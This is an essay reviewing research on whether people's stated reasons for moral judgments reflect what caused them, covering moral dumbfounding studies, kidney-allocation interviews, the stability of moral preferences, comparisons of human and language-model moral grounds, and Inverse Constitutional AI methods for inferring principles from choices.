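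Participants may also have already given some weight to the arguments they offered. Most people see some value in both privacy and security. A participant who defends surveillance may be citing a consideration she had in mind when she first answered but thought less important than privacy. It was not her reason for her original answer, but she may still take it to count in favour of surveillance. Hall and colleagues could have checked this by asking participants to list considerations on both sides before rating the statements.

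Hall and colleagues think their results support theories in which people judge by intuition and then construct reasons. They also see a difficulty for those theories, because if people had strong gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong, but often did not.

### Julie and Mark

The best-known theory of this kind is the social intuitionist model, which Haidt (2001) proposed in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*. In this model, a moral judgment usually comes to mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of having weighed anything up. Reasoning typically starts afterwards, when the person looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made. The model is called social because people can influence each other's judgments, both through arguments, which work mainly by triggering new intuitions, and without giving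 any arguments. Haidt thinks people only rarely reason their way to a judgment against their first intuition, or come to feel differently about a case by thinking it over alone.

If Haidt is right, the reasons people give for a moral judgment are seldom what led them to it. His most famous evidence comes from interviews reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). In one story used in the interviews, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on summer vacation from college, are travelling in France and decide one night to have sex. Julie is on the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret and feel closer to each other afterwards.

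Most people immediately said that it was wrong for the siblings to have sex. When they mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception, and when they said that the siblings would be hurt, he pointed out that no harm was done. Haidt reports that many eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

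The share of participants who thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start of the interview to 32% at the end. The other 68% still disapproved, but some of them may have had reasons that satisfied them, so 68% is not necessarily the rate of dumbfounding, though it is sometimes taken as that. The study was also small, with a final sample of 30, and the report never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal (McHugh, 2018, *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*).

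The argument from these interviews is that harm was not participants' reason for condemning the siblings, because they still condemn them after they are told that there was no harm. This works only if participants accept that there was no harm, and an interviewer who insists on it may change what they say without changing what they believe.

### Whether people believed the story

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. The students gave an average rating of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that sex would not damage the relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

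Royzman and colleagues then gave 28 other students an interview like the original one, and 21 of them disapproved of what the siblings did. These students could pick reasons from a list, add their own, or choose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. The interviewer then argued that the act was consensual, safe, private and free of regrets, and that no harm "has occurred or will occur".

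Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons students picked from the list fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason. By the signs Haidt used, most of them were dumbfounded. But when the experimenters asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, some students could not explain it, but most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

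The students even withdrew reasons that the interviewer had not challenged. Several had said that the act *could* have harmed the siblings, which can be true even if it did not. Ten had objected that incest was wrong in itself. Pointing out that no harm occurred doesn't rebut that objection, but seven of the ten went on to say that they had no strong reason. These students seem to have been trying to give the kind of answer that the conversation called for, like shoppers who don't mention the position of the stockings.

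In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason for their judgment. They gave 53 students three surveys over a semester, and 68% of the students disapproved of the siblings' act. Only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of those 14 disapproved anyway, and the researchers interviewed them. One changed her verdict, and another changed her mind about harmless violations. A third explained that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth acknowledged the inconsistency but kept both his principle and his verdict. Royzman and colleagues concluded that one student in 53 was dumbfounded, which is not significantly more than zero.

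The study does not show that dumbfounding is as rare as that fraction suggests. Most of the 53 could not have counted as dumbfounded, however they reached their verdicts, because they either approved of the act or held a belief that the researchers accepted as a reason. Of the four who disapproved without such a reason, one was dumbfounded, or one of three if we exclude the man who was only reporting what society thinks. With so few people, we can't infer much from either fraction about people in general.

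### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, Cillian McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) tried to elicit dumbfounding under more controlled conditions. They first interviewed people about four stories, and participants admitted to having no reason for their judgments 17% of the time. They then replaced the interviewer with a computer, which removes some of the social pressure. In these versions, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample chose the option admitting they had no reason. The figures rise to 32% and 24% if we include people who wrote only something like "it's just wrong".

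Whether to include them is partly a philosophical question. "Incest is wrong" is a general principle, and it implies that Julie and Mark acted wrongly. Royzman and colleagues found that students who gave such answers were more likely to say, in a later survey, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if it harms nobody. This suggests that the answers express a real view. But if someone can say nothing more in favour of the principle than in favour of the verdict, the principle needs justifying as much as the verdict did.

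*Reasons or Rationalisations*, a later paper by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, objects that Royzman's method confuses endorsing a reason with judging on the basis of it. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says that getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition is on, so the beach will be crowded anyway. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat endorses this reason for staying away, but it had no part in his decision. Similarly, a student who says, when asked, that incest would damage the siblings' relationship may have condemned the incest before she thought of that reason.

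McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to write down their reasons for condemning the siblings before the computer argued with them. Later, they asked everyone how the act could be wrong if it harmed nobody, and offered the answers "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". They counted people who chose the second answer as dumbfounded. They also used Royzman's questions to find out who believed that the act was harmful or that breaking a norm is wrong in itself. They then calculated how common dumbfounding was under increasingly strict rules for deciding that a person had a reason.

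| People counted as having a reason, and left out | Dumbfounded in study 1 | Dumbfounded in study 2 | Dumbfounded in study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Those who endorsed a harm-based or norm-based reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Those who endorsed such a reason and had also written it down | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
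| The same, but a harm-based reason counts only if they also apply it to other risky activities | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The second row applies Royzman's own rule, which still leaves nine dumbfounded people in the largest study. Of the 84 people who endorsed neither reason, 59 saw nothing wrong with the act. The other 25 condemned it, and nine of them could not think of a reason. Nobody interviewed these nine, so some may have been reporting what society thinks, as Royzman's student was. Even so, this evidence makes it hard to argue that dumbfounding doesn't exist.

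McHugh and colleagues also found that endorsing one of these reasons did not guarantee disapproval. In the largest study, 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act had endorsed a harm-based or norm-based reason against it. The researchers take this to show that endorsing a reason is poor evidence that a person's verdict rests on it. They are right that endorsement alone doesn't establish this, but people can consistently think that an act will have some bad consequences and is still permissible, because a reason against an act can be outweighed.

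The stricter rules have the opposite problem. The last row counts a harm-based reason only if the person also condemned boxing, contact sports and potentially harmful activities in general. Only one of the 111 people in the second study endorsed the harm-based reason, wrote it down and applied it this consistently. But someone can think that risking a lifelong relationship with a sibling is worse than risking a broken nose, and McHugh and colleagues accept that people may use narrower principles about harm. Requiring people to have written a reason down is more sensible, but the experiments on double effect suggest that people's verdicts can follow distinctions they can't state. Someone who says "I can't think of a reason" may have been influenced by a consideration that doesn't come to mind a few minutes later.

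### The risk of harm

One such consideration may be that the siblings took a risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. We condemn the driver because he could have killed someone, so the fact that he did not is irrelevant. This explanation has an advantage over Royzman's because it applies even to people who fully accept that no harm occurred.

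Stanley and colleagues made Julie and Mark first cousins, so that fewer people would choose the most extreme answer. They began by asking 238 people how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, and how wrong it was. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.64. For a story in which a laboratory assistant cooks and eats part of a corpse, it was 0.42.

Further studies added ratings of disgust, which Haidt had proposed as a source of the verdicts. Perceived risk again correlated with condemnation in all six stories, but disgust correlated more strongly in five of them. For the cousins, the correlation with condemnation was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk. Royzman and colleagues had found the reverse in their smaller sample of students, where disgust no longer predicted disapproval once they controlled for whether a student believed that the relationship would survive.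 Correlations cannot show whether disgust or perceived risk came before the verdict. People who are already convinced that an act is wrong may infer that it must be dangerous, and Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their own interviews. A belief that someone acquires because of her verdict cannot be what first led her to it, although, as Royzman and colleagues reply, the students still sincerely believed in the harm and so had a reason to disapprove.

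To test the causal direction, Stanley and colleagues ran an experiment with 636 people. Some read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant ways things could have gone differently, such as the cousins being in Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the wrongness of the cousins' behaviour at 5.04 and the second group at 4.57. For the laboratory assistant, the ratings were 6.46 and 6.11.

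So thinking about risk does make people condemn these acts more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasons make no difference to the verdict. But the effects are small, and people who had read only about Switzerland still tended to condemn the acts. We can't tell from the experiment whether those people had thought of the risks on their own or were responding to something else. They may, for instance, have been judging the people in the story more than the acts. Uhlmann and Zhu found that when someone had done something harmless but offensive, participants were less often dumbfounded when justifying their judgment of the person's character than when justifying their judgment of the act.

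### Whether a reason given afterwards is worth anything

Suppose that, as Haidt would claim, a woman felt that Julie and Mark had done wrong and only then thought of the risk to their relationship. If she says the risk caused her verdict, her explanation is false. The risk may still be a good reason to disapprove, because a consideration can justify a verdict that it did not produce. Some writers also argue that inventing reasons afterwards improves how people later think and judge.

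The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who also worked on the double effect experiments, makes an argument of this kind in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020). He observes that much of what people do comes from habits, instincts and social norms rather than from reasoning about their beliefs and desires. Past rewards have shaped the habits, natural selection has shaped the instincts, and generations of trial and error have shaped many of the norms, so people's behaviour often contains useful information that they have never put into words. Someone who rationalises works out which beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, and then adopts them. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because she did not act on those beliefs and desires but can now reason with them.

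For example, a woman soaks cassava before cooking it because everyone in her village does. When a visitor asks her why, she thinks about it and answers that soaking must remove something harmful. That was never her reason, but she is right, since some cassava contains compounds that release cyanide. If she later runs short of water, she will know to make the cassava safe some other way rather than just skip the soaking.

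Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and to reflective equilibrium. In each case, a person or program becomes able to reason with something it had not yet represented explicitly.

This defence of rationalisation depends on where the behaviour came from. Many people's aversion to incest may well reflect real dangers to children and families, so someone who explains it by those dangers could learn something true, even if Julie and Mark escaped them. But someone who rationalises a prejudice in the same way will come to believe something false. Hall's participants could learn nothing about surveillance from the answers they defended, because the experimenters had produced those answers with a strip of glue.

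Peter Railton and Hanno Sauer focus more on how the intuitions themselves change. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Railton argues that the emotional system behind intuitions learns from experience, forming and correcting expectations about benefits and risks. An intuition can then respond to good reasons that the person has never stated. He rewrites the story of Julie and Mark so that the siblings play Russian roulette and come away unharmed. We would hardly call someone irrational for thinking that the siblings had acted badly, even if she struggled to explain why. Railton mainly discusses learning from experience, but if experience can change intuitions, the arguments that people make and hear presumably could too.

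Sauer defends that further step in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017). He accepts that most moral judgments are fast and automatic, and that people often produce their arguments afterwards. But he thinks conscious reasoning still shapes the judgments, because it forms, maintains and corrects the intuitions that produce them. For example, someone who gave up meat ten years ago after reading about factory farms might now refuse a steak at once, without going through the argument again. If her host asks why and she mentions the farms, her answer comes after the verdict, but it isn't a confabulation, because the argument gave her the intuition.

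Haidt could accept much of this, since his model already allows one person's arguments to change another's intuitions. The disagreement is mostly about how often people educate their own intuitions. Lacewing, who discusses how intuitions might develop into moral expertise, argues that intuition and reason are strongly connected, but only on a broad conception of reason and a narrow conception of expertise. A broad conception of reason is probably necessary here, because if only conscious argument counted as reasoning, most of the learning that Railton describes would not count.

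Sauer's view also allows a reason to be false when a person first gives it and true later. The kidney respondent chose patient A because of A's youth but told the interviewer it was because of A's children. If she repeats this explanation to her friends, she may start to look for dependents whenever she reads about such cases, and the next time she may choose a patient because of them. Her first answer would still have been a confabulation, but a researcher could use it to predict her later verdicts fairly well.

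### Telling education from confabulation

We need evidence about people's later judgments to tell whether defending a verdict educates their intuitions or is only confabulation. If it educates their intuitions, the reasons they gave should start to affect what they decide, whereas confabulation alone would not change their later verdicts.

Some choice blindness studies come close to testing this. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in earlier studies came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds of getting it. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, looked for longer-lasting effects by secretly reversing some of their participants' answers about political issues. One group only had to confirm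 the reversed answers, while another also had to argue for them. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had moved towards the reversed positions, and the group that had given arguments had moved considerably further.

This is good evidence that a justification which played no part in someone's first answer can help to cause a later one. It is weaker evidence that the reasons themselves caused the later answer, because arguing for an answer also makes it more memorable, and participants may have wanted to be consistent with what they thought they had said. The result also does not suggest that the participants were becoming wiser, since the experimenters had chosen which way their opinions would move.

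A better test would use new cases. Researchers could ask 400 people who had chosen patient A to defend the choice, randomly assigning half to argue from A's children and half to argue from the years of life A would gain. Two weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, everyone would choose between a childless patient who would gain twenty-five years and a parent of two who would gain twelve. If the people who had argued from A's children chose the parent more often than the others did, defending that reason would have changed what influences their choices. If both groups chose the parent equally often, but the first group mentioned children more often when explaining their choices, defending that reason would have changed only their explanations.

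A third group could read the arguments without making any, to separate the effect of justifying a choice from the effect of hearing a reason for it. A fourth could defend choosing A with a silly reason, such as A's place in the alphabet. If these people favoured patients whose names came early in the alphabet two weeks later, then defending a verdict could train people's intuitions, but with bad reasons as readily as with good ones.

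## What people report when asked to explain their verdicts

The people who condemned Julie and Mark had to defend a verdict they had already given. Asking people to think aloud while they decide leaves less room for inventing a reason afterwards. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the US public to think aloud while deciding which of two patients should get a kidney (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*).

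### Twenty interviews about kidneys

The interviewers first described life on dialysis and asked participants to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features of a patient should count and which should not. They then chose one patient from each of three pairs. The first pair required a trade-off between two features that the participant had just called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers.

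In the first shared pair, patient A would gain five more years of life, had one more dependent and was of normal weight. Patient B had waited two years longer and could work more hours after the transplant. Fourteen of the 20 chose A. In the second shared pair, A had a dependent and would gain ten years, while B had no dependents and would gain twenty. Twelve chose A.

One participant, P18, began the first shared pair by noting A's five extra years of life and B's two extra years of waiting. P18 thought the difference in waiting time was small, so disregarded it and chose A for the extra years of life. P18 also gave two dependents no more weight than one, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering either way, and described dependents as "more binary". So waiting time and dependents both matter to P18 but didn't affect this choice, though they might have if B had waited eight years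 longer or had no dependents.

Half of the participants (10 of 20) applied a threshold or another non-linear rule to some feature, so an extra year or an extra child did not always add the same amount to a patient's claim. A two-stage model of kidney decisions also drops some features before comparing the rest. Some of the thresholds came partly from the interviewers, who had told everyone that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Four participants gave weight to waiting time mainly once it reached that range.

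P15 used points. In the first shared pair, A got three points (for dependents, years of life and weight) and B got two (for work hours and waiting time). P15 then added that dependents and years of life matter more than the other features, and chose A. Since A had both more points and the more important features, we can't tell from this explanation which of the two led P15 to choose A, and P15 may not have known either. To find out, an interviewer would need a pair in which B gets more points but A has the more important features.

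Four of the 20 changed an opinion they had already stated. P13 had said that work hours should not matter, but was bothered by them when considering the first shared pair, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because they seemed to indicate quality of life. P13 may have cared about this all along and only noticed when faced with two patients. Or the interview may have led P13 to a new view, in which case the earlier statement was true when P13 made it.

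Six participants said they were unsure of their judgments. Some wanted information that the profiles didn't contain, and others filled it in themselves. P14 chose A in the second shared pair after imagining that A had a child who would be a young adult by the time A's ten extra years ran out. But P14 added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." With the same values, P14 might have chosen B after imagining an elderly parent instead of a child.

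### Describing a strategy and recommending one

After the three pairs, the interviewers showed participants five ways of deciding, such as going with one's gut or giving each feature a weight, and asked how well each matched their own. Most participants said that weighting fitted best, but they could say only that one feature mattered more than another, not by how much. Keswani and colleagues also found that participants often confused describing their own strategy with recommending a policy. The researchers treat this as a limitation of this part of the interview and don't report how many participants did it.

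I think the problem probably extends further, because the whole interview invited it.

Participants imagined they were on a committee that writes rules, and had just listed the features that should count. When the pairs appeared, the interviewers asked who *should* get the kidney, but also asked them to share "how you're making your decision".

P7's answer illustrates the difficulty. P7 reported giving the most weight to the chance of a successful transplant and less to dependents, but the profiles did not list a chance of success. P7 may have estimated it from the patients' body weight and other details, and so be reporting how they decided. Or P7 may have been recommending what a hospital should consider, even though they phrased it as an account of their own decision.

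Suppose the kidney respondent, who chose A because of A's youth, says, "I go by dependents." This is false as a description of how she decided, but she may sincerely mean it as a recommendation for how to decide. A researcher who records dependents as her reason doesn't know whether she was claiming that they caused her choice or that they justify it. Mixing these two kinds of claim is also likely to hide some reasons more than others. If she thinks youth shouldn't count, she will leave it out of a recommendation, and a researcher who reads that recommendation as a description of how she decided will miss it.

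Without any help, some participants distinguished the causes of their verdicts from the justifications by naming influences they did not fully endorse. When the interviewers asked whether AI could assist with these decisions, P12, P14 and P16 hoped it might be more objective than they were, because they felt uneasy about using features they believed they were biased towards. One such feature was dependents, which some valued because of their own experience as parents.

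### The same cases on different days

The shared pairs came from a study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, who asked people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants almost never changed their answers to easy cases. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time. Few of these changes seem to be accidental, since participants in the larger of the two experiments were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

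Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise with more people in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, who differed in up to eight features. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them.

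On average, each participant departed from their usual answer to these six pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who chose A on eight occasions out of ten would score 20%. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 35%, because in a short run a coin usually lands on one side more often than the other. Answers to the hardest pairs were therefore much steadier than chance, but far from fixed. People changed their answers more often when they used more features to decide, and when the features favoured different answers.

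A person's verdicts can change even when the considerations she cares about do not. Suppose the kidney respondent cares about both years of life and dependents, and faces a pair in which one patient would gain eight more years of life than the other, who has two more children. She finds the two claims almost equal. On Monday she favours the first patient because of the years, and on Thursday she favours the second because of the children. She counts the same things in a patient's favour on both days, but her motivating reason differs, and she could truthfully give a different explanation each time. The question of why she favours the patient she does therefore has no single answer unless we specify the day.

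To see whether something deeper had changed, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions would choose the same patient. Agreement fell slightly as the sessions got further apart. They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| | Steadier model | Less steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
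| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with less steady answers but steadier models fit the story about Monday and Thursday. The 153 seem to have changed how they weighted different features. But a model fitted to only 60 answers will shift from session to session if the answers are erratic, even if the person's priorities stay the same. Splitting at the median also guarantees that about half the sample counts as unstable, however stable people are in general. The study is therefore better evidence that people lack settled verdicts on hard cases than that they lack settled reasons.

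People in the top row relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they cared about, or getting tired and taking a shortcut. An AI system that learns from their answers should arguably follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which it was from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to ask people for their reasons.

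The researchers asked participants who completed all five sessions to score and rank the influence of each feature. Participants could also describe their strategy in words. In the two groups with steadier answers, the scores were further from each feature's importance in the fitted models. The researchers think this is because these people used few features but still reported relatively many as relevant. The difference between groups was borderline significant for the scores and not significant for the rankings or written descriptions.

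Such over-reporting has several possible explanations. People may have been wrong about what influenced them, as in the experiments on word pairs and stockings. They may also have slipped into saying what ought to matter, although the questions asked about influence. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests another possibility, that people can hold many values without being able to retrieve all of them in any one judgment. A questionnaire that lists all eight features would then remind them of values they hold but did not think of when choosing.

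### When people and language models give different grounds

If one person's stated reasons can vary while her verdict stays the same, two parties can presumably agree on verdicts for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for this in people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They selected 500 short items, 100 from each of the five parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral test cases. Three people from a pool of five annotators judged each item, and seven models judged the same items. For three of the parts, people and models also chose reasons for their verdicts from a fixed list.

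The three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88.3–88.9% of items, and the four smaller open models matched it on 78.5–85.9%. Agreement about the grounds for a verdict was lower. When respondents could tick several principles, overlap was the number of principles both respondents in a pair ticked divided by the number that either ticked. For example, if one ticks harm and respect and the other ticks harm and honesty, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33.

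| Grounds | Between annotators | Between frontier models | Between annotators and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Justice (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The last column looks less alarming when compared with the first. On everyday wrongdoing, annotators and models overlapped by only 0.35, but annotators overlapped with each other by only 0.42. Much of the difference in grounds between people and models therefore also exists among people. Machidon and colleagues accept that a single act can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once, so they do not treat any one choice of grounds as correct.

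There is better evidence that annotators and models differ systematically in how often they cite each ground. In the items about excuses, annotators most often classified an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9% of their choices), while the frontier models and the open models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0% and 55.8%). In one item, someone is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. The models also cited promise-keeping much less often than the annotators, who chose it more than any other principle in this part of the test.

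Machidon and colleagues interpret the toll-booth answers as a sign that the models judged the theft instead of the excuse. This is plausible, but respondents could choose only one label, and the theft is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. In another item, someone is supposed to walk the dog soon but says that he walked it yesterday. Several models also called this morally wrong, though it involves no theft. They may have applied the label to any failure of duty, in which case part of the disagreement is about what the label means.

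The researchers do not treat the stated grounds as causes of the models' verdicts. The same caution applies to the five annotators, who may have decided first and then picked the most suitable item on a list. If the grounds do reflect what drives the verdicts, people and models should reach different verdicts on new cases in which those grounds favour different answers. The study did not test that prediction. Its annotators also shared a broadly Central European background, and newer models or different instructions could change the numbers. The results do show that people and models can agree on a high proportion of verdicts while giving noticeably different reasons why those verdicts are right.

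### Asking what decided it and what should decide it

People can report fairly accurately how they weigh features they know about. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) describes five studies in which people made everyday choices, such as which home to rent or which film to watch, and then reported how they had made them. The weights they reported giving each attribute correlated 0.57–0.86, on average, with the weights that best fitted their choices. Between a third and a half correctly reported their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as chance would predict. Participants were also more accurate than informed outside observers, the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for real awareness.

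We should be cautious about extending this to moral verdicts. People have little reason to hide, even from themselves, that they picked a film for its lead actor, but someone who passed over a patient for being obese may well prefer another explanation. The participants also knew which attributes were involved, whereas people can't report the influence of something they never noticed, such as their mood.

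Interviewers could reduce the confusion between reports and recommendations by asking for them separately. For the kidney respondent, an interview might go like this:

- While she reads the two files, she thinks aloud, and the interviewer notes which considerations come up before she settles on A. A consideration that she mentions only afterwards has a weaker claim to be her motivating reason.
- Straight after the verdict, the interviewer asks, "What decided it for you just now? Please include anything you think shouldn't have counted." This gives her permission to mention A's youth even if she disapproves of favouring the young.
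- Later, the interviewer asks, "If a hospital wanted a rule for cases like this, what should decide it?" She can now answer "years of life gained" without implying that she had thought of it earlier.
- A few days later, she judges a similar pair in which A is childless, mixed in with other pairs. If she had said that A's children decided it but still chooses A, the interviewer has some reason to doubt her report.

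The last step is only a rough check, since she might have changed her mind or chosen A for a different reason the second time. Repeating both pairs would help, because people often give different answers when asked about the same hard case twice.

The order of the questions could also affect what people report. To test this, an interviewer could ask half the participants about the hospital's rule before asking what decided their own verdict. If these people described their verdicts in terms of the rule more often than the others did, thinking about what should count would be distorting their reports of what did count. We can't check for this in the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, because everyone discussed which features should count before seeing any patients.

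## Principles and decision rules fitted to verdicts

A researcher who doubts the kidney respondent's account of herself can ignore it and study whom she chooses. With enough verdicts, the researcher can look for a principle or formula that fits most of them and use it to predict the next one. This doesn't depend on the respondent's memory or candour. But the researcher still needs a way to tell whether the principle is the respondent's own, and often the only evidence is how many of her verdicts it matches.

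### Inverse Constitutional AI

Companies that build chatbots ask people to choose the better of two replies to a prompt, and use large numbers of these choices to train a model to write replies people prefer. The choices usually come without reasons. In another method, constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (the constitution), and a language model uses it to judge replies. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed this method in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They started from people's choices and looked for a constitution that would let a language model reproduce them.

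Formally, they want the list *c*, of at most *n* principles, that maximises

agreement(*p*ₒ, *p*_M(*c*))

*p*ₒ stands for the original choices, and *p*_M(*c*) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The limit on *n* keeps the list short enough to read. The formula does not depend on how people reached their choices.

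The search has five steps:

1. A language model receives a pair of texts with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It repeats this for other pairs.
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random, to get rid of near-duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first text, favours the second or isn't relevant.
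5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or don't help. It ranks the others by how many choices they get right minus how many they get wrong, and keeps the top *n*.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to those rules. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human choices between chatbot replies. A "default annotator", a language model that picks the better reply without a constitution, already agreed with most of these choices, so a constitution could improve agreement only a little. To make the test harder, they reversed every choice, fitted constitutions to half of the reversed set and tested them on the other half. With a constitution, the model matched 61% of the reversed choices, compared with 34% for the default annotator.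 In smaller runs, with 65 pairs for fitting and 65 for testing, the figures were 66% and 27%.

The gap between 61% and 34% is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who knew that the choices were reversed could have matched about 66% by flipping all of the default annotator's answers. But the method had to infer the reversal from examples, and it expressed the result in principles that people can read and edit. The reversed set also shows that a good fit is weak evidence about reasons. Nobody made those choices, so a constitution that fits them cannot describe why anyone made them.

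Findeis and colleagues write that their principles correlate with people's choices, but that they cannot show that anyone used the principles, and that quite different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. Their software displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution. One principle they tested, to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity", matched about 57% of the choices to which it applied in two large collections of conversations with chatbots. People are unlikely to have consciously wanted replies to be too long. Length may have swayed them without their noticing, or longer replies may have contained more of what they wanted. In either case, a chatbot trained on these choices could learn to be long-winded, so the principle is worth knowing about even if nobody used it.

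The researchers also generated "personal constitutions" of three principles each for two users, one from nine choices and the other from twelve, and did not hold back any choices for testing. With so few choices, some principles will fit by luck. If a principle has nothing to do with what a user cares about, and so matches each choice with a probability of one half, it has about a 2% chance of matching at least eight of nine choices and looking like an excellent explanation.

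### Twenty comparisons

Suppose the kidney respondent judges 20 pairs of patients. In each pair, the younger patient is also the one with dependents, and she picks that patient 18 times. "Prefer the younger patient" and "prefer the patient with dependents" both match those 18 verdicts and contradict the other two, so each would score 18 − 2 = 16 in the fifth step of the search. If the constitution had room for only one principle, the program would have no good basis for choosing between them. Even 2,000 verdicts on pairs of the same kind would not break the tie.

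A few pairs on which the two principles disagree would help a great deal. Suppose she follows one of the principles but departs from it at random one time in ten, and we start out thinking both equally likely. She chooses between a younger patient without dependents and an older patient with some. If she goes by youth, she will pick the younger patient 90% of the time, and if she goes by dependents, only 10% of the time. So each time she picks the younger patient, the odds in favour of youth increase ninefold. After three such choices in a row, they are 729 to 1.

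These odds compare only two principles. Younger patients usually gain more years of life from a transplant, so "prefer whoever gains the most years" might fit all 23 verdicts as well as a preference for youth does. To rule it out, the researcher would need pairs in which the younger patient gains fewer years, and would have to think of including them. Having a language model propose hundreds of principles makes overlooking the right one less likely, but still possible.

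If the researcher varies everything that matters and the respondent keeps choosing the younger patient, we will know that the patients' youth influences her, but not whether she endorses that. When she sees her results, she might be dismayed that she passed over so many parents, and say that dependents should have decided it. Or she might say that the young should come first, and that she had been too embarrassed to admit it. Her verdicts are the same in both cases. A principle of favoring the young would be much like Rawls's explications, which can match people's judgments whether or not people accept them on reflection.

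### What a list of principles leaves out

The search could keep both principles instead of choosing one. They never conflict in the first 20 pairs, so the constitution would still match 18 verdicts. But they conflict in every pair where the younger patient is childless, and the list doesn't specify which principle takes priority.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Findeis co-authored, argues that for this reason a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. A decision rule also needs what the paper calls an executor, which turns the list into choices. The executor is usually a language model that reads the whole list and decides which principles matter in each case, but it could also be a majority vote among the principles that apply. Clifford and colleagues compared these two executors on the same principles,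 using six sets of language models and three collections of choices between chatbot replies. On average, the executors agreed on only 73% of the pairs of replies.

This weakens the claim that a constitution explains people's choices, because in more than a quarter of cases the choice depended on who or what applied it. Even single principles were ambiguous. When two language models both treated a principle as relevant, they agreed on which reply it favoured only 73% of the time. By the same measure, one model agreed with itself about 81% of the time.

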